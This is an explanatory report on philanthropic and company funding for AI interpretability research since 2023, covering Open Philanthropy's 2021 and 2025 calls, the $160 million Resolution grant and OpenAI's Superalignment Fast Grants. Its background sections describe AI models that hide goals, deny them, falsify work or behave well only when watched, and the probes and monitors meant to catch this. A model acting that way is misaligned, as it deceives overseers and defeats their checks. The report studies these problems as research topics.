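# Philanthropic and company funding for interpretability research since 2023

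## What interpretability research is and how it gets paid for

Interpretability research tries to explain or predict what an AI model does from its internal workings. It mostly studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers design the training process, which produces the mechanisms inside the model. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), developers do not need to understand those mechanisms and in almost all cases do not. Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, compiled that review on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that also funds work in the field. Since 2023 the rest of the money has come from other philanthropies, AI companies and private investors.

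### Looking inside a model

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Its weights are the numbers set by training, which stay the same from one input to the next. Anyone who has the model can record its activations, but it is hard to know what they mean.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property, such as whether a statement is false. They label a set of examples, run the model on each, record the activations at some layer and fit the classifier to the labels. In the simplest version the recorded activations form a vector *h*, and the probe computes

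p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where fitting has chosen the vector *w* and the number *b* so that *p* comes out near 1 for false statements and near 0 for true ones. Sharkey and colleagues point to two weaknesses. A probe can find only a concept that somebody has already defined well enough to label. It also picks up correlations, so the activations may carry information about falsehood that the model never uses.

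Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a model without choosing them in advance. Most single neurons respond to many unrelated things, apparently because models store more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few candidate concepts, called features. Its first half converts the activations into a much longer list, with one entry per feature and nearly every entry zero, and its second half rebuilds the activations from that list. A person or another AI model then looks at the passages that activate a feature and names it. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writes that Anthropic, the AI company he heads, found over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model. He thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

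Researchers can also steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. One way is to add a fixed vector that seems to represent some concept. Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in one of its models, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Mechanistic interpretability, the more ambitious branch, tries to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". A probe doesn't require this analysis and can give useful warnings even if nobody understands why it works. Funders do not always separate mechanistic work from probing. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, put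 both under "model transparency" in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which makes funding for mechanistic work hard to count.

Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering are white-box methods, which use a model's weights or activations. Black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) found that, to public knowledge, companies had given outside auditors of their leading models black-box access and some documentation. An outside researcher who wants activations therefore usually has to study a model whose weights are public.

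### A lie detector and its rival

Suppose a company wants to catch its model lying to users (all numbers here are invented). Researchers have 10,000 honest answers and 100 lies from the model, and they know which are which because they set up the lies themselves. Two detectors score every answer. One is a probe on the model's activations, and the other is a second language model that reads the transcript and rates how suspicious it looks. Reading the transcript is the obvious thing to try first, so it is the baseline, the simpler or cheaper method that a new method must beat to show that it is useful.

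The researchers set each detector's threshold so that 1% of honest answers trigger a false alarm. Without equal false alarm rates, comparing the detectors would mean little, because either one could catch every lie by flagging every answer.

| Detector (invented figures) | False alarms among 10,000 honest answers | Lies caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 100 | 60 |
| Second model alone | 100 | 70 |
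| Both together, stricter thresholds | at most 100 | 79 |

The probe does better than chance, since flagging answers at random at that rate would catch about one lie. But it does worse than the baseline, so a company that could run only one detector would run the second model.

When both detectors run and an alarm from either counts, the false alarms add up, so the researchers tighten each threshold to 0.5%, or 50 false alarms each. At these settings the probe catches 48 lies and the second model catches 61. Both catch 30 of these lies, so together they catch 48 + 61 − 30 = 79. That is nine more than the second model caught alone, with no more false alarms. The pair does better because the two detectors miss different lies. If the probe had caught only lies that the second model also caught, the pair would have found 61, fewer than the 70 the second model caught alone.

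Cost can also change which method is better. A probe uses numbers the model has already computed, so it can run on every answer, whereas the second model has to process the whole transcript. If the budget covers running the second model on only one answer in ten, that model can catch only about 10 of the 100 lies, whatever its threshold.

A safety payoff is a demonstrated gain in detecting, preventing or correcting harmful model behaviour over the best available baseline. By this standard, only the nine extra lies the probe caught count as a payoff, not the full 60. Even an excellent scientific discovery about how models represent falsehood would not count by itself.

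The false-alarm rate needs to be fixed because it can greatly change how much a probe catches. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by tool-using AI agents, a probe whose threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent falsified something. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. Some funders include a comparison with the baseline in their terms. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to its call, required applicants working on white-box applications to compare their methods with the strongest black-box ones. It also accepted that a probe weaker than the baseline could be useful if the two combined beat the baseline alone.

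### The case from hidden deception

Interpretability is supposed to make AI safer mainly by exposing deception. Amodei worries that training could unintentionally give a model the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power. Such a model might behave well whenever people test it, so its behaviour would be poor evidence of whether it is deceptive. He compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. If a model's internal processing is harder to fake than its answers, a tool that reads the processing could expose a lie or a hidden goal that the outputs do not reveal. In the long run, he hopes for a "brain scan" that would find a wide range of such problems.

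In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) constructed a case where outputs alone can't show whether a model is lying. Two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is lying, because researchers had trained the goal into only that model. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a second model reading them has no basis for telling which denial is false. A probe told the two apart almost perfectly, though the paper describes earlier comparisons between probes and black-box monitors as mixed.

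Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, no longer accepts the argument from deception. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he objects that it holds black-box methods to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. Models pack many concepts into the same neurons, and the best tools for separating them make errors. Black-box methods also have more room to improve than the argument assumes. Testers can have another model read a model's written reasoning, ask many copies the same question and look for inconsistencies, or build traps that tempt a model into revealing its intent. Barring a breakthrough, he expects neither approach to provide highly reliable safeguards against systems far smarter than people. He would keep interpretability as one imperfect signal among several because its mistakes differ from those of the other methods.

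The main question is whether it is easier to read a model's internals correctly than to know whether its outputs can be trusted. The hidden-goal case shows that it can be, at least for models that researchers have built for the purpose. The case does not show how often real deception takes that form, and only comparisons on realistic tasks can measure how much a white-box method adds there.

Funders have reasons to pay for interpretability research besides catching lies. Amodei mentions lenders that must by law explain their mortgage decisions, and scientists who want to know what a model has learned about proteins. He also expects Anthropic to seek a commercial advantage from interpretability.

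### Who decides, and what outsiders can see

Money reaches interpretability researchers in several forms, which differ in who chooses the work and in how much of the choice becomes public.

| Form | Who chooses the work | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals: a public call that names the research the funder wants and invites applications | The funder's staff and advisers, who write the list and select applicants | The call and the winners, seldom the rejected proposals |
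| Invited grant: the funder seeks out the recipient | The funder's staff | Recipient, amount and a short purpose, if the funder publishes them |
| Regranting: chosen individuals get a budget and make grants on their own judgement | Each regrantor | The grant and the amount; reasons vary |
| General support: a grant to an organisation that is not tied to one project | The organisation's leaders, once the funder has agreed | One total, with no split by project |
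| Fellowship: a stipend for a limited period, often with a mentor | Programme staff and mentors | Names of fellows and their papers, seldom the cost per topic |
| Company salaries and compute | Company managers | Papers and job advertisements, seldom a budget |
| Venture investment: investors buy a share of a start-up | Investors and founders | The size of an announced funding round, seldom the research spending |

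A funder that issues a request for proposals shapes research as much by choosing the topics as by choosing which applicants to fund. In its 2025 request, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and starred its favourites. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest. Staff then invited the strong applicants to submit plans and a budget, and aimed to decide within roughly two months. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million. Open Philanthropy said the list was biased toward areas its evaluators already knew and was not meant to rank the most important research.

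Outsiders can see less of how invited grants are decided. In a guide for would-be grantees from about 2023, Open Philanthropy said it expected to find most opportunities through searching and networking and to fund very few unsolicited proposals. One staff member investigates a candidate, talks to the candidate and to others, and writes up the case for internal discussion. That write-up would be the best evidence of why a grant was made, but the public gets something much shorter. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, its databases hold the "vast majority" of its grants, typically added within a few months, though some entries group similar grants and staff withhold a few for safety or privacy. Until mid-2025, most grants also had a page with a brief summary of the recipient's work.

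EA Funds, where fund managers make grants from donors' money, also explains its grants less than it once did. Its managers used to publish reports with their reasoning but found them time-consuming. A later database lists each grant's fund, project summary, recipient and amount. Regranting moves the choice of grants further from the original donor. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled site whose figures need checking, regrantors on the platform Manifund have budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each.

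How far anyone can check these lists depends on the funder's legal form. Kavate (2024), in *Legacy Foundations Love Listing Out Their Grants. Billionaire Givers?*, explains that American private foundations must name their grantees in tax filings, which outsiders can read only a few years later. Donors who give through limited liability companies or donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor recommends gifts) do not have to disclose their individual grants this way. Open Philanthropy typically recommended its grants to a donor-advised fund, so its own database is the main public record, and tax filings can only partly confirm it.

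Company funding is even harder to trace. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in interpretability start-ups, but he gave no amount for either. An announced investment round includes a figure, but a start-up may spend the money on sales as well as research.

These gaps limit what anyone can say about funders' motives, but the timing and terms of funding still offer some evidence. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that researchers had found few cases where interpretability outperformed black-box methods, but it still starred the application of white-box techniques. A funder can reasonably pay to find out whether a method works, and Open Philanthropy asked for baselines. If funders followed evidence of safety benefits, funding should have grown where methods beat their baselines and shrunk where they kept losing. If the field's appeal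 drew them, the argument from deception and demonstrations like the bridge-obsessed chatbot should have been enough to attract money and sustain it through poor results. More mundane explanations are also possible, such as evaluators favouring what they know, or academics finding much of the research easy to take up because it doesn't need a huge computing budget.

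## Open Philanthropy's calls and grants

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Interpretability was one of four research directions in the call, along with forecasting risks, improving human feedback and making models truthful. In 2025 Open Philanthropy issued a larger call for technical safety research, in which it asked for quite different work from interpretability researchers.

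### The 2021 call

*Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021) set out the terms for that direction. Bergal and Beckstead ran the call, but Chris Olah, who had championed mechanistic interpretability for several years, wrote this part. He asked for work that would turn trained networks into algorithms a person could read, so that auditors could catch unanticipated safety problems.

Developers can test for problems they anticipate and train the model to avoid them. Olah worried about problems nobody thinks to test for, and about models that behave well in training but differently afterwards. Software engineers face a similar difficulty and deal with it partly by reading the code. A neural network has no readable code, but Olah compared its weights to a program's machine instructions, which people can sometimes translate back into readable code. He cited Circuits, a series of articles on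 image models to which he had contributed, as evidence that researchers could already do this with neural networks on a small scale.

Olah's conditions followed from that goal. A project had to map the weights of standard, widely used networks to understandable algorithms, without assuming in advance which computations it would find. The method also needed a plausible path to explaining a whole network, although Olah preferred a rigorous account of one small part to a looser account of everything. A probe for a property chosen in advance would probably not have qualified. The conditions did not require a comparison with black-box methods.

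Olah acknowledged that the field had far to go. Researchers had reverse-engineered about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that was the best-understood network. The largest circuit anyone had worked out had about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model. He suggested two ways to close the gap. One was to look for repeated structure, since some circuits in early vision are rotated or rescaled copies of each other, and treating them as one had simplified the analysis by a factor of up to 50. The other was to separate the unrelated things that a single neuron can respond to, which researchers later tried to do with sparse autoencoders.

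Two of his remarks bear on why the field attracted people and money. He recommended finding new features and circuits as a low-risk starter project, because someone who looks will reliably find something interesting. He also thought that fully explaining one network might make society much more willing to invest in this work. So the person who wrote the terms already thought an impressive demonstration might bring in funding, whether or not it made any model safer.

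Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, responded in *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP* (2021). He called his thoughts off-the-cuff and said he was no expert in interpretability. He agreed with nearly all of the prompt and would have gone slightly further in favouring work on tiny pieces of networks. He thought the field's problem was that researchers almost never understood anything well at any scale, rather than that good methods scaled badly. If they learned to explain small pieces well, he thought there was a very good chance that they could eventually automate the steps and apply them to the largest models.

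He also proposed testing whether researchers understand a piece of a network by having them replace it without hurting performance, an idea he took from the Circuits work on curve detectors. Researchers had switched off a set of neurons that seemed to detect curves, and the network's accuracy fell by 3.3%. They then substituted a hand-written curve-detecting algorithm, which recovered half of the loss. Christiano thought that a successful replacement would be much stronger evidence of understanding than anything else the field had, but he had doubts about this particular result. The sample was small, and switching neurons off might do unusual damage, in which case even a crude substitute could recover half the loss. Curve detectors might also be among the easiest circuits to explain.

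For safety, Christiano mainly wanted a warning if a model was behaving well only because people were watching, which a reasonably complete account of its thinking would reveal. He expected the method to become less reliable if developers trained models not to show bad thoughts, since models would then learn to hide them, but he still thought the warning would be valuable.

Both men measured progress by how well researchers understood a network. Christiano's replacement test would show whether an explanation is right, but a correct explanation might not help researchers catch more misbehaviour than they would by reading the model's outputs.

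### The awards and the years after

Good Ventures is Open Philanthropy's main funder. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* reports a total of $16,604,737 awarded in April 2022 across all research directions, and lists six recipients under interpretability: David Bau at Northeastern, Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton, Surya Ganguli at Stanford and Roger Grosse at Toronto.

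The notice does not list amounts for individual people or directions. It names 24 recipients. Equal grants would have given interpretability a quarter of the total, or about $4.2 million, but there is no particular reason to think the grants were equal, and the list may be incomplete.

The list has also changed. Open Philanthropy's earlier page of the same title, from 2022, gives a total of $14,459,002, which differs from the current total by more than $2 million. Good Ventures notes that the amount changed in May 2025 but gives no reason. Both versions name 24 people, but four of the names differ. In the interpretability group, the earlier page lists Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang instead of Ganguli and Belinkov, so a third of the group's names differ. It gives no institution for any of the four people who no longer appear.

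Open Philanthropy also funded some interpretability work outside the call. It recommended $562,128 over two years to Northeastern University for Bau's research on interpreting large language models, following up on his April 2022 award. It listed the grant in 2022, so the money should have lasted into 2024.

Open Philanthropy had very few people making technical safety grants in this period. A forum writer guessed that it had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for the whole subject. Peter Favaloro, who worked on these grants, replied before the 2025 call that a lack of staff had limited grantmaking too much over the previous year or two. He said this was partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. But he added that when he and his colleagues looked for missed opportunities, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

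If staff time was the limit, a good interpretability proposal could have gone unfunded because nobody had time to read it, and low spending is weak evidence of what the funder thought of the field. If good proposals were scarce, more staff would have helped only by getting researchers to propose better projects. Favaloro partly believed both explanations. By then he was preparing an open call and building a new team to work alongside Ajeya Cotra, who already made grants in the area.

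### The 2025 call

Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million on the new call over five months, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would usually range from $50,000 to $5 million. The application deadline was 15 April 2025.

Staff aimed to answer each 300-word expression of interest within two weeks. They would probably need only the fuller plan that followed and a short video call to decide on a small grant, but they wanted to talk through their biggest doubts about larger ones. Every award also had to pass legal checks before payment.

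The money could cover computing and access to commercial models, or salaries for a project of six months to two years. It could also start an academic laboratory, support an existing nonprofit, or found a new one, though Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for new nonprofits. It wanted applications from both specialists and people who had barely thought about the topics. It described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding.

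Staff sorted the 21 research areas into five groups. They marked their favourites with stars and used daggers to warn applicants about areas where the bar would be high.

| Group | Areas | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
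| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 3 |

Model transparency has seven of the areas, a third of the total, but only one of the eight stars. Four of the five adversarial areas are starred, and those four mostly involve attacking models or stress-testing safety measures. The count of areas probably overstates how much Open Philanthropy favoured interpretability, because it partly reflects how finely staff divided a subject they knew. Two of the transparency areas are also about building different models, which either do more of their reasoning in plain language or have more readable designs. However, the starred area under "trust from first principles" is white-box estimation of rare misbehaviour, which uses activations to predict what a model will do. This report counts that as interpretability too, which brings the total to two of the eight stars.

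The stars show which work Open Philanthropy was most eager to see, though neither count shows how it meant to divide the money. Within model transparency, it starred applications of white-box techniques, the area closest to a test of usefulness. It did not star the search for features or the study of small "toy" networks that researchers can explain completely. In 2021, its interpretability call had been entirely for that sort of basic reverse-engineering.

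Open Philanthropy was unusually candid about its limits. It had admitted that the list leaned toward areas its evaluators knew. It also wrote that the topic of more transparent architectures, one of the areas marked with a dagger, had historically had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from useless ones. The funder thus recognised that an idea can attract researchers for the wrong reasons, but it said this only about designing new architectures, not about explaining existing models, where its staff presumably felt more confident.

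### What applicants had to show

Open Philanthropy wanted the required comparison between white-box applications and black-box methods to be demanding. It suggested fixing an objective and the data and model access that researchers may use, then checking whether any white-box method, alone or in combination, could beat the best black-box method. A steering project, for example, would have to compete against prompting (asking the model to behave differently) and fine-tuning (training it further on examples). One of the guide's examples was a steering experiment that had failed to beat prompting.

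According to the guide, staff thought that current interpretability techniques could not achieve many of the safety goals they listed, because the explanations were not faithful enough to what models compute. They wanted some applicants to find out why. Open Philanthropy starred this area despite the lack of results, which could reflect a sensible bet on future payoff or an attachment to the field that poor results would not easily change. The baseline requirement helps only if Open Philanthropy acts on the answers, for instance by declining to renew work that keeps losing to the baselines.

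Applicants who wanted to monitor activations with probes faced a similar rule. If they had plenty of labelled examples, they had to compare the probe with a language model fine-tuned on the same examples. If labels were scarce, a suitably prompted model was an acceptable baseline. Without this rule, a probe trained on thousands of labels might beat a model that had seen none, and the advantage could come from the labels rather than from access to the activations. Open Philanthropy was most interested in probes that detect falsehoods, since a reliable lie detector would help expose many other kinds of bad behaviour. As far as its staff knew, nobody had yet shown that probes were useful for realistic oversight.

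Open Philanthropy wanted to fund a range of approaches to finding features. Sparse autoencoders were the most widely studied approach, and many researchers were already improving them. The guide called them a significant breakthrough but noted that they leave errors that seem important and persistent, can miss the most basic concepts, and may pick out very specific features where a model uses a more general one. Applicants had to name the weakness their project would address. Other things being equal, Open Philanthropy was more likely to fund a substantially different method than a small modification that improved a familiar metric. Possible methods included searching for concepts that a model does not represent as a single direction in its activations, and decomposing the model's weights.

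Staff warned that a flexible probe can find a concept that the model never learned to represent. One check is to retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels. If it reaches 92% accuracy on the real labels and 88% on the shuffled ones (invented numbers), most of its success comes from its own ability to memorise and is little evidence about the model. Another check is to change the supposed representation and see whether the model's output changes as expected.

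The starred area on rare misbehaviour comes from a simple difficulty with testing. If a model does something terrible with probability *p* on a random input, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is one in a billion, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of producing the bad output, but a company that runs the model many billions of times would still expect to see it. Importance sampling, a black-box method, makes the output more common in the tests and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Activation extrapolation, a white-box method, models the distribution of activations and uses it to estimate how likely the output is. According to the guide, importance sampling had performed better in an earlier comparison. Open Philanthropy still preferred to fund activation extrapolation, because it might keep working for behaviour that is too rare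 or too complicated to trigger for importance sampling to find.

In two of these areas, Open Philanthropy backed a white-box method that had performed worse than its baseline. For rare misbehaviour, it gave a specific reason that researchers can test by using events just common enough for brute-force sampling to measure and seeing which method's estimate comes closest. Its reason for backing steering was less specific. Some researchers believe that steering generalises better from limited data than prompting or fine-tuning, and Open Philanthropy wanted someone to check.

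It is much less clear what Open Philanthropy paid out through the call than what it asked for. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million in 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding together, but does not give a separate figure for the call or list its winners. The $40 million is therefore only a planned amount, and it would be a mistake to infer from seven areas out of 21 that a third of it was interpretability funding.

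### Too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving was still short of staff a year after the call closed, although the sums had grown enormously. It often ended hiring rounds with fewer people than planned. In a May 2026 hiring notice, it estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

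The notice describes three ways of finding grants: staff can respond to proposals, often reshaping them; renew and enlarge grants to organisations that have done well; or identify a gap, recruit a founder and help set up a new organisation. As its staff came to expect powerful AI sooner, Coefficient Giving shifted towards founding organisations, because it had not received good applications for many of the gaps it saw. This takes far more staff time per dollar, so Coefficient Giving closed one of its requests for proposals to make room. The 2025 technical call had a fixed deadline from the start, so its ending was not in itself a sign that staff time was short.

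A commenter on the notice doubted that money had to sit idle. He named five organisations, including Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another safety funder, hires some of its grantmakers temporarily to investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that works.

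The reply gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have room for more money. It might want other funders, or the extra spending might be worthwhile but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. It might have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for someone to review it. Only the last of these reasons, and part of the one before, is about staff. The rest are about judgement and coordination between funders. The commenter seems right that there were faster ways to give money to established organisations. But his examples don't cover the slower work of creating new ones, which was due to take up much of the added staff time.

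By September 2026 Coefficient Giving had also dropped steps that delayed grants, and a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved an initial $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after staff first talked to its founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Coefficient Giving still called staff time the main limit on its work.

When fewer people make faster decisions, the results depend more on what those people happen to know. Open Philanthropy had already acknowledged a bias toward familiar subjects in its 2025 call. An open call lets strangers propose ideas the staff have not considered, whereas staff recruit founders to fill gaps they already see. This could help interpretability or hurt it, depending on who is on the team. The September update highlights four large recipients: Resolution, which works on alignment theory; Redwood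 Research, known for work on controlling models that may not be trustworthy; Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress; and Tsimerman's institute. None of them is mainly an interpretability organisation, but they are only examples from a blog post, and there could easily be smaller interpretability grants that it does not mention.

The same month, Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for "ambitious AI safety initiatives" aimed at problems that nobody has taken responsibility for. It compares these initiatives to the institutions around other dangerous industries, such as incident investigators in aviation and independent auditors in finance. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, the call offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, with more for exceptional teams. The $20 million figure is four times the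 top of the usual range in 2025. Tailwind is mostly for people prepared to start an organisation, whereas the 2025 call easily accommodated a professor seeking two years of salaries to compare probes with a baseline.

### From Timaeus to Resolution

It is easy to overstate how closely Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is connected to interpretability. The connection begins with Timaeus, a small nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, to alignment. Timaeus uses it to study how a model's training data and design determine its behavior in new situations.

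Manifund (2026) reports that Timaeus got its first funding in August 2023, when four Manifund regrantors, Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch, gave it $143,000. A month earlier, smaller regrants had gone to more typical interpretability work. Neuronpedia received $2,500, its first funding, and now provides open-source interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, received $25,000 for six months of work and released a widely used software library for sparse autoencoders.

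These small grants had large results, but Manifund reported them while raising money for its next round, and it picked these successes from a longer list. These examples show that regrantors can find good people early, but not how often they do so or whether the tools made any model safer.

Open Philanthropy funded Timaeus later. Its grants list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses, about 11 times the original regrant. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, which copies what appears to be the funder's own description, splits this total into two grants in January 2025 for work on singular learning theory.

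In June 2026 the founders of Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, to launch a nonprofit, first called Sequent and soon renamed Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads its research, and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus is among the founders. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants to have principled reasons to believe that the system will behave well. It plans to combine theory and experiments, have AI systems do much of the research, and grow to 40 to 80 staff within two years.

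Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving in the week of 10 July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million as firm, including a small budget for regranting to other researchers. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, and Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now. Coefficient Giving has confirmed the amount and that it is a record for its AI safety work. By August or so, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff.

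The grant is real, though partly conditional. It went to Resolution for a broad programme, with Timaeus as one of the founding groups. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* nevertheless uses it to calculate a return on the $143,000 regrant from 2023. The article credits Timaeus with 20% of the grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. The resulting 53-fold return would make the regrant worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all its regranting.

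The calculation counts the conditional money as if Resolution already had it. With only the firm $108 million, the same steps give a 36-fold return and about $5.15 million, just short of Manifund's budget. The 20% is also a guess. More fundamentally, the method treats a later donation as the payoff, but persuading a bigger funder doesn't show that a nonprofit's research will be useful.

How much of the $160 million is for interpretability? Resolution gives no split by subject. When it launched, it listed five areas that it was excited about, and none of them carries that name:

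- Scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided
- Learning theory, including Timaeus's speciality
- Heuristic arguments, which cover mechanistic understanding of what models know and the estimation of very unlikely outputs
- Game theory
- "Personas", or simple patterns in how a model behaves across training and within a text

Heuristic arguments come closest to interpretability, since they address the problem of estimating unlikely outputs, which Open Philanthropy starred in 2025. Learning theory is a borderline case because it tries to explain how training produces a model's behaviour, which may or may not involve examining the model's internals. Research on scalable oversight and game theory mostly doesn't require looking inside a model.

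Resolution planned to cover only some of these areas at first, and the final choice depends on which research directors it recruits. When Coefficient Giving approved the grant, it may not have known how much would go to interpretability. The grant is nearly ten times the total awarded from the 2021 call, so a tally of interpretability funding depends heavily on whether it counts all of the grant or none of it.

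## OpenAI's fast grants and other company grants to outside researchers

On 14 December 2023, between Open Philanthropy's two calls, OpenAI announced $10 million for outside research on the safety of superhuman AI systems, including interpretability. It later contributed money for outside researchers to a fund shared with other developers and to a British government programme. In 2026 its nonprofit parent announced far larger plans.

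### The December 2023 call

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* started from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method companies use to train models to behave. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which nobody could reliably check for danger. It thought such systems could arrive within ten years.

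OpenAI offered academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and OpenAI particularly wanted newcomers. Its *Superalignment Fast Grants* page described the task as a "solvable machine learning problem". Applications were due by 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised answers within four weeks of the deadline.

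The announcement had separate entries for weak-to-strong generalisation, scalable oversight and interpretability. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation studies whether a strong model can learn what a weaker supervisor intends without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Under interpretability, OpenAI asked how people could understand a model's internals, and whether they could use that understanding to build "an AI lie detector". A fourth entry covered all other directions, including honesty, resistance to attack, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

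The idea of a lie detector sums up the argument for interpretability based on hidden deception. OpenAI set much looser terms for it than Olah had set in 2021, and either a probe or an attempt to reverse-engineer a whole circuit would have fit them. The announcement also did not ask for a comparison with black-box methods, which Open Philanthropy later required.

### How much of the money was Schmidt's

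OpenAI launched the programme "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former chief executive of Google, but the announcement did not specify each one's share of the $10 million. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023), one of the OpenAI staff behind the call, thanked Schmidt for his support but gave no figure. A commenter on a forum post by Yadav claimed, without giving a source, that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic ventures, and that OpenAI handled the publicity and administration.

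Tax filings are consistent with the claim. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI reported $5,023,159 in contributions in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, up from $1,611 the year before. The figure fell to $4,433 in 2024. Somebody probably gave the nonprofit about $5 million in the year of the announcement, which would be half of the programme's funding, but Fortune (2024) reported that the filing did not disclose the source.

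The nonprofit then paid out $4,927,000 in superalignment grants during 2024, almost the same amount as the gift. This suggests that the gift funded the grants, but the nonprofit already had net assets of $18.6 million before 2023 and could have paid for them without it.

Schmidt most likely supplied about half of the money, but OpenAI ran the programme, so it makes sense to treat the grants as OpenAI's when considering who shaped the research. In a tally of who paid, about $5 million probably belongs under Schmidt's philanthropy, which has since run its own calls for proposals.

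### Who received it

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 has 14 entries marked "Superalignment Research Grant", for 13 American institutions.

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
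| University of Michigan (two awards) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St Louis | $133,000 |
| Total | $4,927,000 |

Half of these awards were for $200,000 or less, and the two largest were under half of the advertised maximum. Cornell and Pennsylvania each received exactly the amount of a fellowship, so those grants may have supported one student each. The larger entries could combine several projects at one university.

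The table accounts for slightly less than half of the $10 million. It omits individuals and foreign organisations, to whom the nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 in 2024. But OpenAI had invited individual researchers to apply, and the University of Oxford won a grant. Either another part of OpenAI or Schmidt paid Oxford, or the nonprofit did so in a different year.

Another part of OpenAI may well have paid for the grants. In its 2023 return, OpenAI said it had given more than $15 million of support to outside organisations, counting both grants and free use of its software, but the nonprofit's own grants came to $2.6 million. The commercial side evidently makes gifts too, which the nonprofit's return does not itemise. It is also possible that OpenAI never spent the full $10 million.

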